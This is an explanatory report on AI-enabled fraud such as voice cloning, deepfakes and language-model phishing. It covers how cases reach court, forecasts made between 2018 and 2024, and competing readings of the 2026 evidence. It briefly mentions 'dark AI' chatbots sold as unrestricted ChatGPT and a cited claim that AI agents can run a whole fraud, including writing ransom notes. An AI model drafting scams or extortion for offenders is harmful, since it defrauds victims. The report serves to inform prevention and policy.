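# AI-enabled fraud and impersonation: what prosecuted cases show and how they compare with the forecasts

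## How AI is used in fraud, and how a fraud becomes a court case

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which the offender uses artificial intelligence (AI) to deceive, for example with a cloned voice, a faked face or machine-written text. Most of the schemes are older than the technology. Impostors were phoning grandparents and forging payment orders long before software could imitate a voice. With AI, they can impersonate people more convincingly and write faster.

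Victims in the United States can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It received just over a million complaints in 2025, of which about 22,000 mentioned AI, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). A complaint is one person's account of what happened, and it must pass through several stages before it can lead to a court's finding of guilt. A fraud, or the use of AI in it, can be left out of the record at any of these stages.

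### What the tools do

A voice clone is synthetic speech that software produces from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. A fraudster can use it to speak, or play a clip, as someone's daughter or manager. The FBI's public warning *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) describes short clips in which a supposed relative in a crisis asks for money, and clips that get an impostor into someone else's bank account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. That result may not carry over to real fraud, since a frightened parent might do worse, and a bookkeeper who hangs up and calls the manager back doesn't need to judge the voice at all.

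A deepfake is video, an image or audio that AI has generated or altered to show something that did not happen. Fraudsters make recorded deepfakes in advance, such as a fake celebrity endorsement of an investment, a photograph for a forged driving licence, or a short clip to "prove" that an online admirer exists. They can show the same recording to any number of people but cannot use it to answer questions.

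Face-swap software puts one person's face on another's, and it can do this during a live video call while the fraudster talks and moves. According to the FBI, criminals have impersonated company executives and police officers, among others, in live video chats. Mismatches between the video and the sound sometimes reveal the swap. The FBI notes that in online job interviews, an applicant's lips may not match the audio, and a cough or sneeze may be heard but not seen.

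Fraudsters use language models, which are AI systems that write text, to draft phishing emails, scam scripts and chat replies, and to translate them without the spelling mistakes that used to give foreign scammers away. With a language model, one operator can keep up thousands of chats that each read differently. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people chatted for five minutes and then mistook text from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, for human writing 77% of the time.

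Fraudsters who use these tools still need other means to find victims, receive the money and launder it. They need telephone numbers, advertisements or a dating profile to reach people, and an account or a cryptocurrency wallet for the payment. The account often belongs to a money mule, a person who receives or passes on the proceeds of fraud through their bank account.

That division of labour has become less clear at both the start and the end of a fraud. Language models can research a target once somebody has chosen one, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email that a model wrote from an AI-written profile of the recipient. At the laundering stage, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, found in banks' reports that criminals had opened accounts with identities they were suspected of faking with AI, and had used those accounts to receive and launder money from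 other frauds. People still moved the money in these cases, using false papers that AI had supplied. The reports recorded the banks' suspicions, which no court had tested.

### The main types of fraud

In a distress scam, or grandparent scam, a caller claims that a relative is in trouble and needs money at once. A voice clone can imitate the relative's voice, though many callers have relied only on crying and a bad phone connection. The FBI reports that callers have begun to pose as other family members and close friends, and to claim a wider range of emergencies.

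Other impostors pose as police officers, tax collectors or bank investigators, and demand a payment or offer help that requires one. In July 2026 the FBI warned of scammers who posed as its staff, used AI-generated videos in their promotional material and targeted people who had already lost money to fraud.

In business email compromise, a fraudster posing as an executive or supplier gets an organisation to send a payment. The fraudster usually writes from a hacked or look-alike email account, and FinCEN says the usual target is an employee with access to the company's finances. The fraudster can use a language model to write the email, and a cloned voice or swapped face to confirm the request if the employee hesitates.

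Impostors also try to get past companies' screening. Some submit faked documents or faces to pass a bank's identity checks. Others disguise themselves in remote job interviews. The FBI says their goal generally appears to be access to the employer's private network rather than an immediate payment.

In romance and investment fraud, fraudsters use an online relationship or a fake endorsement to persuade the victim to pay into a false investment. A website or app shows invented profits, and when the victim tries to withdraw them, the fraudsters demand "taxes" and "fees". According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency version and force trafficked people to do the work. Fraudsters can use AI-generated photographs, chat replies and celebrity videos to keep the victim convinced.

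In phishing, a fraudster poses as a trusted sender in messages meant to obtain passwords, data or money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one target, with the right names and a plausible reason for writing. Either can be the whole fraud or the first step in a larger one, as when a stolen email password leads to a business email compromise.

### AI-enabled fraud and AI as bait

In "AI as bait" fraud, fraudsters exploit AI's popularity by using it only as a selling point. This is not in itself AI-enabled fraud. Two invented cases show the difference.

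A retired teacher answers the telephone and hears a voice that sounds like her son's, sobbing and saying that he has hurt someone in a car accident. Someone claiming to be a lawyer then takes over the call and asks for £6,000 in bail. Her son is at work, and the caller used AI to clone his voice from videos he had posted online. This is AI-enabled fraud because the deception relies on the cloned voice.

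Some frauds use AI as bait. For example, a dentist pays £6,000 into a website that advertises an "AI trading robot" with guaranteed returns of 3% a week. The robot does not exist, and the site's owner typed in the balance that the dentist sees on the screen. The same fraud would have worked with a system for betting on races or a gold mine.

The two can overlap. If the website's owner had advertised the robot with a deepfake of a well-known banker, the advertisement would make the case count as AI-enabled fraud. Complaint data do not separate the two, because IC3 attaches its "AI Related" label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. The teacher and the dentist would both fall under that label.

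### From the fraud to the verdict

For a fraud to reach a court, the victim must first notice it. People who have paid into a false investment may believe in it for months. Even victims who notice the loss may not notice the AI. The FBI thinks that many victims do not realise how far AI may have been involved, though this is an inference and not a count. Victims also suspect AI where there was none. Someone who has read about voice cloning may assume that a voice was cloned when the caller was a good mimic or said very little.

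The victim must then report the fraud. Bengio and colleagues observe that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. No one has to prove a fraud before reporting it.

Police can open an investigation on suspicion alone, but with limited staff they leave many reports uninvestigated. When they do investigate, they naturally follow payments, telephone records and internet accounts, because these lead to people and the fake itself seldom does. Bengio and colleagues count the difficulty of tracing AI-generated content to its maker among the main problems for policymakers. Tracing is hardest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Unless officers seize a device containing the software, source recordings or chat logs, their only evidence that a voice was synthetic may be the victim's word.

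To arrest someone in the United States, police need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime took place and that this person committed it. A federal judge considers the same question at the defendant's first appearance, according to the U.S. Courts' public guide *Criminal Cases*. The suspect police can identify may be a money mule or a courier who collected cash at the door. That person may never have heard the call or known how the voice was made.

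To charge someone with a federal felony, a prosecutor needs the approval of a grand jury, a panel of citizens who review the prosecutor's evidence, unless the defendant waives that requirement. Not every state has this rule, according to the Justice Department's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process*. Probable cause is the legal minimum for charging too, but federal prosecutors use a higher standard. Under the Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution*, as reproduced by DAC-IPAD, a Defense Department advisory committee, they should also believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough to win a conviction and keep it on appeal.

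Prosecutors in England and Wales apply a similar test. They ask whether a court is more likely than not to convict, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest, according to the law firm JD Spicer's *What Evidence Does the CPS Need to Charge Someone in the UK?* Under Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance, they should stop weak cases quickly if further investigation cannot strengthen them.

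Prosecutors can most easily leave AI out of a case at this stage, even when the case is otherwise going well. At trial the government must prove the elements of the offence, meaning the facts that the law makes part of the crime, "beyond a reasonable doubt", in the Justice Department's phrase. For wire fraud, a common federal charge, the elements are broadly a scheme to obtain money by deception, an intent to defraud and the use of electronic communications. The government does not have to prove which software the defendant used. A prosecutor can therefore avoid a technical dispute over whether a voice was cloned by writing that the defendant "impersonated the victim's grandson".

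A conviction then follows from a verdict or a guilty plea. More than 90% of federal defendants plead guilty, according to the U.S. Courts. When they do, no jury hears the evidence. The defendant admits the offence and usually a short statement of facts, which may not mention AI. At a trial, the jury decides whether the defendant committed the fraud, and it can convict without agreeing on how the voice was produced. So a conviction does not by itself establish that a deepfake was used, even if the police said one was.

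Federal sentencing comes roughly eight weeks after conviction. The judge has a report from the probation office and can weigh information that played no part in the conviction. The judge generally needs to find only that a disputed fact is more likely true than not. AI use that the charge left out can therefore count at sentencing, for instance as a sign of careful planning, on weaker proof than a trial would have required.

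### A worked example

The table follows 1,000 AI-enabled frauds through these stages. Every rate in it is invented to show the arithmetic, and none is an estimate for any country.

| Stage | Invented share that gets this far from the stage before | Frauds left | Of these, AI use known or on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud takes place | – | 1,000 | – |
| Victim notices | 80% | 800 | 400 |
| Victim reports | 25% | 200 | 100 |
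| Police investigate | 30% | 60 | 30 |
| Police identify a suspect | 30% | 18 | 9 |
| Police arrest the suspect | 2 in 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Prosecutor charges | 5 in 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Court convicts | 9 in 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Judge passes sentence | all | 9 | 2 |

The last column rests on further invented assumptions. Half of the victims who notice the fraud also realise that AI played a part, and the share stays at half through to the arrest stage. Prosecutors mention AI in three of their ten cases, and it appears in the facts behind two of the nine convictions. A search of the court files for AI would find two cases out of 1,000, even though no single stage in the table removes an especially large share of cases and the courts convict nearly everyone prosecuted.

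Working backwards from verdicts to frauds is much harder. Nine convictions would also result from 10,000 frauds if only 2.5% of the victims who noticed had reported them, instead of 25%. A researcher who doesn't know the reporting rate cannot tell these two situations apart. This year's verdicts also concern frauds from earlier years, when the tools were worse and fewer people had them.

The table also shows a separate offender for each fraud, but a real gang can commit many. One defendant may have run a call centre with hundreds of victims, and prosecutors may build the case on the dozen whose payments they can document best. The conviction appears once in the court's records, which may not mention the other victims.

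## What was predicted between 2018 and 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, academics, police agencies, a British cyber-security agency and the consulting firm Deloitte made eight prominent forecasts of how criminals would use AI. Most forecasters brought experts together to imagine crimes because they had few real cases to study. Some specified a time frame for their predictions, but only Deloitte gave a headline figure for losses.

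### Expert workshops, 2018 to 2020

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, cyber security, drones and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the conclusions a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The report covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by early 2023.

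Their argument about fraud starts from a trade-off between the number of people an attacker can target and the chance of fooling each one. An attacker who sends the same phishing email to a million people will fool very few of them. Researching one target and writing a tailored message is more likely to work, but it takes skill and time, so the attacker can do it for only a few people. If AI did the research and writing, an attacker could send tailored messages in bulk, including to people who had never been worth the effort. The attacker might not need to speak the victim's language.

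*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also predicted new kinds of attack. Most people cannot mimic another person's voice realistically, but software was starting to do it, and the paper saw no obvious reason why cloned speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording. It also predicted that chatbots might win people's trust over longer conversations and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat".

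Brundage and colleagues described their scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Their general predictions applied only if defences were inadequate, which makes them hard to refute, because anyone could have credited the defences if attacks had not increased. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, and they warned that investigators might struggle to tell AI from human labour in a successful phishing campaign. One of their expectations, that spear phishing would become more common relative to other phishing, is specific enough to test.

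University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop in February 2019 that produced a ranking of imagined crimes, looking up to 15 years ahead. The 31 delegates included 14 academics, 10 people from public bodies such as the police and the Home Office, and 7 from companies. In small groups, they rated the crimes on four measures: harm, profit to the criminal, achievability (how feasible the crime was) and "defeatability", where a high rating meant the crime would be hard to stop. For each measure, they arranged sticky notes on a grid with one space at either extreme and four in the middle, so they had to decide which crimes stood out.

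The organisers averaged the groups' ratings for 18 crimes and combined them with this formula:

severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum measures how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second measures how much damage it would do. The formula takes the lower of the two, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging.

Audio and video impersonation ranked as the greatest concern. Delegates imagined a criminal posing as someone's child on a video call to elderly parents to get their money. Its lowest score on the four measures was for profit, because impostors would probably find individuals easier to rob than institutions. Tailored phishing was also among the six crimes of greatest concern. "Snake oil", the workshop's name for fraud that uses AI as bait, ranked in the middle group, and the organisers doubted that it was a use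 of AI for crime.

Nobody can check a ranking like this against events. The delegates placed impersonation above burglary by small robots, for example, without estimating how often either would happen.

The most detailed forecast about fraud was *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency, Europol. UNICRI (2020) announced the report's release in November 2020, eight months after a workshop with cybercrime investigators and other specialists. The report separates documented misuse from future scenarios, which it describes as not yet supported by evidence.

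Several of those scenarios concern fraud. In one, a cloned voice would make an old scam far more convincing, in which an acquaintance writes to say they are stranded abroad without money. An ordinary telephone call passes through no filter that might flag the fake. A language model could learn a chief executive's writing style from a few samples and use it for business email compromise. Criminals could feed faked faces and voices into the video checks that banks use to open accounts, and there were already anecdotes of such attempts. Software could also sort potential victims during the first three emails, so that the scammer spent time only on people likely to pay.

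Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol gave no date for these predictions beyond the "near future". They also asked why criminals had made so little use of deepfakes since the technology became well known in 2017. They suggested that people soon expose a fake, that convincing video took a lot of skill, and that ordinary tricks were cheaper and worked well enough. The first reason applies to videos posted in public but hardly at all to private phone calls. They expected the skill barrier to fall as easier tools appeared. Better software would not determine whether ordinary tricks still worked well enough.

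### Official warnings, 2021 to 2024

On 10 March 2021 the FBI sent businesses a notice about synthetic content, its term for generated or manipulated media. Its main prediction was that malicious actors "almost certainly will leverage synthetic content for cyber and foreign influence ..." within 12 to 18 months (Sewell, 2021, *FBI Warns That Deepfakes Will Be Used Increasingly in Foreign Influence Operations*). The FBI expected both criminals and foreign states to use synthetic content for spear phishing and other manipulation (CyberScoop, *FBI alert warns of Russian, Chinese use of deepfake content*). The notice also covered "Business Identity Compromise", in which attackers imitate corporate figures (ExecutiveGov).

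The forecast's time limit ran out between March and September 2022. The forecast was easy to satisfy because a single attack would have been enough, and the FBI believed that foreign influence campaigns were already using synthetic content when it issued the notice.

Europol's study of deepfakes, *Facing reality?* (April 2022), drew on discussions among more than 80 law-enforcement experts about the trends they believed would affect their work until 2030. The experts expected specialists to sell deepfakes as a service to criminals who could not make them. Europol thought software would soon be able to impersonate people in real time, and it cited a reported theft of $35 million that used a cloned executive's voice. It also warned that there was no reliable way to detect manipulated faces in digital identity checks. But it said the outcome depends on the whole checking process, and it suggested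 asking people to do something awkward on camera, such as moving a hand across the face.

Europol repeated an estimate from a 2020 book that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The estimate has little bearing on fraud, since people make most synthetic media for harmless purposes such as games. Europol also drew on the UCL ranking and on its own joint report from 2020. Because the forecasters read one another's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent judgements would be.

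In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Europol examined how criminals might use language models. Its specialists tested potentially criminal uses of the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in workshops, according to eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*. TechMarketView's *Europol highlights the impact of generative AI on law enforcement* (2023) reported that they chose ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used model, and that they concluded such models could help with a significant number of criminal activities. They thought its ability to write code would be particularly useful to criminals who could not program. Such an exercise can show what a model will write for a police specialist, but not how many criminals would use the text or how many victims would believe it.

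*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covered the two years from 24 January 2024. The NCSC used classified intelligence as well as public sources, and each of its probability terms stands for a fixed range of probabilities. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. It also expected that, in the period to 2025, everyone, regardless of their knowledge of security, would find it difficult to tell whether an email or password-reset request was genuine.

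The NCSC also expected AI to give less-skilled criminals a "significant uplift" in phishing and similar deception, from a low base, and to give organised crime groups and states a smaller one. It did not explain how to measure uplift, but it named an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. That sign is ambiguous, because recorded attacks can also increase when more people take up crime or when companies get better at detecting intrusions. The forecast was about cyber attacks, which overlap with fraud mainly in phishing. The NCSC has since extended its outlook to 2027.

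### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, "could enable" fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, a compound growth rate of 32% a year.

These numbers do not quite fit together. Four years of growth at 32% gives

12.3 × 1.32⁴ ≈ 37.3

or about $37 billion. To reach $40 billion, losses would have to grow by about 34% a year. The gap is small enough to be the result of generous rounding, and it matters much less than the question of what the $12.3 billion measures.

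Deloitte's staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud in IC3's annual report for how much generative AI might increase it. They then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, relying on past trends and their colleagues' judgement. Because the calculation starts from all 26 types, the $12.3 billion and the $40 billion both appear to be totals for fraud of every kind, most of which may have involved no AI.

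On that reading, AI's contribution is only the part of the increase that would not have happened without it. If losses would have grown by 5% a year without AI (an invented rate), they would have reached about $15 billion in 2027, and AI would be responsible for the other $25 billion. Deloitte published no such comparison. Without one, even an accurate forecast of the total would not show how much AI had added.

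Others soon dropped the distinction. Auto Finance News wrote of losses "tied to gen AI" rising from $12.3 billion to $40 billion, as if AI had caused all of the 2023 losses. Deloitte's own wording had made this mistake easy. Deloitte estimated that "generative AI email fraud" could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario, but the only past figure it gave for comparison was the $2.7 billion the FBI recorded for all business email compromise in 2022.

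The headline figure also depends heavily on the forecast's assumptions. In the conservative scenario, losses reach only about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update. That is growth of roughly 16% a year, half the headline rate.

### Six checkable predictions

Together, the forecasters made six testable predictions. They rarely said what would count as "common" or "steep", so anyone testing the predictions has to choose a threshold.

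1. Cloned-voice calls to families become common. The UCL delegates imagined a version of this with video, and Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol described the distress call itself. The best confirmation would come from callers' own equipment. If police searched the computers of many distress-scam gangs and regularly found cloning software alongside recordings of the victims' relatives, the prediction would be right. If they kept finding only scripts and people who were good at crying, it would be wrong. A rise in the number of victims who say they recognised the voice would be weaker support.

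2. Criminals impersonate executives to obtain large payments. This follows from the FBI's notice and from Europol's work on deepfakes. It concerns the size of the payments more than their number, so a few cases would confirm it, provided that investigators had both the payment records and good evidence of the fake, such as a recording of the call. It would fail if the famous cases turned out to be the work of insiders or ordinary mimics. A stronger claim, that deepfakes have changed business email compromise as a whole, would require them to account for a substantial share of its losses.

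3. Automated phishing increases in both volume and success. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to relax the trade-off between the two, so a test has to measure both. Suppose that a gang sends a million identical emails and fools one recipient in 1,000, which makes 1,000 victims. A rival gang sends 10,000 tailored emails and fools one in 20, which makes 500. If AI let the rival send a million tailored emails with the same success, it would have 50,000 victims. (All these numbers are invented.) Confirmation would need counts of messages and response rates from the same period, with some evidence that AI wrote the messages. If volume rose while the response rate fell, AI would merely have produced more spam.

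4. Faked faces defeat identity checks. Here the useful evidence is a list of accounts that criminals actually opened with a synthetic or swapped face, perhaps compiled by a bank that went back over accounts used for money laundering. Statistics on blocked attempts cannot confirm the prediction, because every blocked attempt is a fake that failed. The prediction would be wrong if testers and investigators found that fakes almost never passed, or that they stopped passing once banks added live tests of the kind Europol suggested.

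5. Unskilled offenders gain abilities they lacked. NCSC analysts made the clearest version of this claim, and Europol's specialists reached a similar view about programming. Court files could confirm it if they showed defendants with no technical background relying on a model for work they could not do themselves, such as writing fluent messages in a language they did not speak. It would count against the prediction if most offenders who used AI had run similar frauds before, with the same skills. Defendants who bought a finished tool are harder to classify. Criminals sold phishing kits and other services to beginners long before language models, so a purchase proves a new ability only if the AI part of the tool made the difference.

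6. Total losses rise steeply. Deloitte supplied the only figures to test. Losses of around $40 billion across the same 26 types of fraud in 2027 would confirm the headline, and losses below the conservative $22 billion would refute it. Anything in between would leave room for argument, and on the usual timetable the FBI will not publish its 2027 totals until 2028. To connect a rise with AI, researchers would also have to show that losses grew faster in the types of fraud that AI helps most than in the others. Inflation, cryptocurrency prices and a greater willingness to report can all push up the total without any help from AI.

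### Frauds missing from the forecasts

These documents barely mention some frauds that the FBI now warns about, such as deepfakes of celebrities endorsing fake investments. The UCL delegates considered fake videos of public figures, but as a way to manipulate public support. Europol mentioned deepfakes in "false advertising", but was concerned about bad publicity for a targeted company. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol came closest, describing a fake video of a chief executive that moves a company's share price. In that scheme the criminal profits from the stock market, whereas in the celebrity version the viewers pay the criminal directly.

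The forecasters did not foresee scam compounds where trafficked people do the work. Brundage and colleagues predicted that chatbots would gain people's trust through long conversations, which is much of the work in a romance fraud. But they and later forecasters expected AI to replace the people doing that work. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol called people "the one real considerable expense" of a scam and assumed that criminals would automate to save money. A gang that pays its workers little or nothing has less reason to automate, and it can give them language models to make them faster.

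The forecasts also omit fake job applicants, although the forecasters knew of most of the techniques involved. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol described "Katie Jones", a 2019 LinkedIn profile with an AI-generated photograph that had connected with American officials, probably to gather intelligence. Europol knew that faster networks would let people alter their faces during video conferences. The forecasters pictured impostors who wanted a payment, a password or a bank account, rather than a job.

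## Three readings of the record so far

By 2026 people could compare the forecasts with complaints, arrests and offenders' own conversations, but they still disagreed about how AI had affected fraud. Police organisations and security companies mostly hold that AI has already changed fraud and that court cases do not yet reflect the change. Criminologists who read cybercrime forums see AI as one more tool for old schemes. Bengio and colleagues think the data are too poor to measure the effect.

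### AI has already changed fraud

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) offers the broadest reading, calling technology and AI a "force multiplier". INTERPOL argues that AI has made fraud easier to take up, because sellers on the dark web offer affordable kits with voice clones, video avatars and biometric data. Established gangs can use AI to reach more people and make each approach more convincing. INTERPOL also thinks AI has made traditional detection methods and public warnings largely ineffective. It expects fraud to escalate over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming more available and fraud costs little to start.

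Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) offers a reason for the courts' delay, a widening "velocity gap" between criminals and police. Criminals exploit the time between registering a web address and the police acting against it. Investigators face encrypted messages and have to request records from companies in other countries, which may have deleted them by the time the request arrives. If Europol is right, a shortage of convictions is normal in the early years of a real change. But these obstacles aren't specific to AI, and they would slow a case against human callers just as much.

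The FBI has been more cautious. It gave AI its own section in the IC3 report for the first time in nearly 25 years, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Jose Perez, operations director of its criminal and cyber branch, wrote in the introduction that cybercrime would keep evolving as the world adopted technologies such as AI (Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026)). The bureau also believes its AI figures may be too low (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). A trade journalist went further in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), calling the $893 million in AI-related losses "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is a floor only if losses from AI cases that victims didn't recognize exceed those from complaints in which AI was only bait or was wrongly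 suspected.

Other officials have spoken more broadly. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, said in 2025 that "the very DNA of organised crime is changing" (MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*), referring to digital platforms, illicit finance and geopolitical instability as well as new technology. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime held a meeting on fraud with INTERPOL in February 2026. In its announcement, INTERPOL (2026) described modern fraud as "technology-enabled", a term that would also cover fraud by text message.

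The best-known number on this side is that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. INTERPOL (2026) announced it as a key finding of its assessment without naming a source, but a footnote in the assessment cites Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. Chainalysis used payments recorded on blockchains, the public ledgers of cryptocurrency transactions, to separate scam operations linked to AI vendors from those without such links. The linked operations took $3.2 million each and the others took $719,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

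These figures are revenues, so they leave out what the gangs spent. AI may not have caused the difference, because a big gang has more money for AI tools and would probably have stolen more than a small gang even without them. The comparison can also understate AI's effect, because scammers who use free chatbots pay no AI vendor and are counted in the group without links. A fairer test would compare the same gangs before and after they bought the tools.

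Using survey data from 36 member countries, INTERPOL similarly linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa and reported that losses had risen from $192 million to $484 million since 2024. It attributed the rise mainly to AI-facilitated scams, the theft of login details and automated social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information). Criminals used the last two methods before generative AI existed, so not all of the increase can be attributed to AI.

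Many of these claims come from companies with something to sell. INTERPOL cites the security company Group-IB for the claim that ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice convincingly, and the AI developer Anthropic for the claim that AI agents can run an entire fraud. The steps it lists for such a fraud include working out a ransom and writing the ransom note, which are more extortion than deception. A month later, Europol still described such agents as a developing driver of crime. Bitdefender, which sells security software, repeated INTERPOL's warnings but conceded that "classic scams still dominate".

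Police have their own interests. Europol, for example, uses the velocity gap to argue for better access to companies' data, aligned rules on how long companies keep it, and more AI for police forces. But police also see payment trails and case files that outsiders cannot, so their interests are a reason to ask for the underlying figures rather than to dismiss the claims.

### AI is one more tool in old frauds

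People who hold this view think AI mainly helps fraudsters tell a convincing story, which was already easy, and helps them much less with receiving the money.

Their best evidence is what offenders tell each other. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground. They narrowed it to 97,895 threads that touched on AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and the team later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

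One group of researchers' main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic". They found that offenders had adopted AI piecemeal, mostly in schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Beginners got little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots for criminals, but people claiming to have developed one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Even the automated schemes took a lot of human work, such as editing text and spacing out posts so that platforms would not notice the bots.

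Automation can also work against the scammers who use it. Some romance scammers complained that potential victims now went to chatbots for company, and that people who had seen a lot of AI-generated content were harder to fool. A few advised charging more for conversation with a real person.

The researchers argue, in part, that if AI had transformed these crimes, someone on the forums would be selling the tools or at least writing guides to them, and they found neither. But people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The forums are also open to anyone, so professional groups may do business elsewhere, perhaps in the markets where INTERPOL reports seeing deepfake kits. An advertisement for a kit, however, does not prove that anyone bought it or that it worked.

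Hughes and colleagues accept that their data offer little direct insight into deepfake fraud against companies or consumers. They are most confident about hacking. They found that criminals used AI far more for emails, conversations, images and audio, which matter most in fraud, than for hacking. Their evidence therefore supports "don't panic" better for malware than for impersonation.

A second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), compared how often AI came up in discussions of different stages of fraud. It collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and sorted the communities into six stages, from technical preparation to laundering. Only 1,102 of the posts and comments mentioned AI, 682 of them in the hacking community. The execution and laundering stages together accounted for eight.

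Those two stages would have few mentions in any case, because they hold only about 4.7% of the material. An even spread would have given them about 52 mentions, or about 24 if we leave out the hacking community, where AI talk is unusually common. Even 24 is three times what the researchers found. But "execution" here means a community about banks and their security. Someone discussing how to win a victim's trust would more likely post in the general fraud community. The study placed that community in an earlier stage, where it accounted for nearly all of the 286 mentions.

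The police reports that warn about AI also describe a great deal of ordinary equipment and labour. Europol says most online fraud now depends on "SIM farms", racks of devices holding hundreds of SIM cards each, which criminals use to send texts and open fake accounts in bulk. In October 2025, police arrested a Latvian group whose farm ran 40,000 cards and had helped customers create more than 49 million online accounts. INTERPOL reports that traffickers have taken people of nearly 80 nationalities to scam centres and forced many of them to commit fraud. It also describes gangs in Southeast Asia that buy phishing kits from Eastern Europe and hire networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

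The Chainalysis report behind the 4.5 figure can also be read as an account of fraud that relies on cheap texts. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) introduced the report's estimate of $17 billion in stolen cryptocurrency with the fake toll reminders that millions of Americans have received, which can be written without AI. But a gang that depends on SIM cards and forced labour may still steal more with AI than without it, so its dependence on them doesn't show how much AI adds.

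The Hong Kong government put the position most briefly in July 2026, when Sun Dong, the technology secretary, wrote that AI was "merely one of the tools or means" of committing blackmail (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*). He was answering a legislator who had asked how many blackmail cases involved deepfakes, and explaining why the police kept no separate count. His reply concerned blackmail, not fraud, and described how the law classifies crimes. A tool can still change a crime considerably, as the car changed bank robbery.

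### The data cannot yet decide

Bengio and colleagues accept that criminals use AI for fraud and that some victims have suffered serious harm. They are unsure how often it happens and how much damage it does, because systematic data on both are limited. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and databases of reported incidents, and very little comes from studies of whole populations. A thousand documented cases would prove that AI-enabled fraud happens, but without the total number of frauds, nobody could work out what share involved AI or whether that share was growing.

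Incident databases can also misstate a source's findings and make one company's figures look like independent evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. In January 2026 it logged the Chainalysis report as an incident. The entry's AI-generated summary, in OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), attributed a 1,400% surge in cases and $14 billion in losses to scammers' use of AI tools. Chainalysis itself did not attribute all crypto fraud to AI, since it compared scams with and without links to AI vendors. The OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view, but someone who saw the $14 billion there and the 4.5 figure in INTERPOL's assessment could easily take them for two independent official findings, even though both come from Chainalysis.

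Bengio and colleagues take a position on one point, judging in a table on cybersecurity threats that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to a recent rise in phishing and deepfakes. Their reasons are that current AI can do the work and that several sources report criminals using it. This is a sound argument that AI contributed something, but it doesn't show whether AI accounts for a small share of the rise or most of it. Much of the supporting material also comes from companies.

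Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this caution has a drawback. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A bank deciding whether to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity cannot wait for a population study, and needs to know only whether a clone can get through and roughly how much a mistake would cost.

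### Does AI add losses or replace older methods?

Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year using scripts its staff write, then switches to a language model. If it still steals $10 million a year, all of its fraud is now AI-enabled, but AI has added nothing to the losses. If it steals $14 million, it has gained $4 million, but some of that may have come from people a rival gang would otherwise have robbed. Complaint data would show the full $10 million or $14 million as AI-related losses, which is more than AI added in either case.

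If INTERPOL is right, a gang's takings should jump after it adopts AI, and the total number of victims should rise without a matching fall in the number defrauded by gangs that don't use AI. If Hughes and colleagues are right, AI should turn up in more and more frauds while total losses stay close to their earlier path, and earnings per attempt should fall as more scammers target the same people. If the data cannot settle the question, the answer should change with the researcher's guess about what losses would have been without AI.

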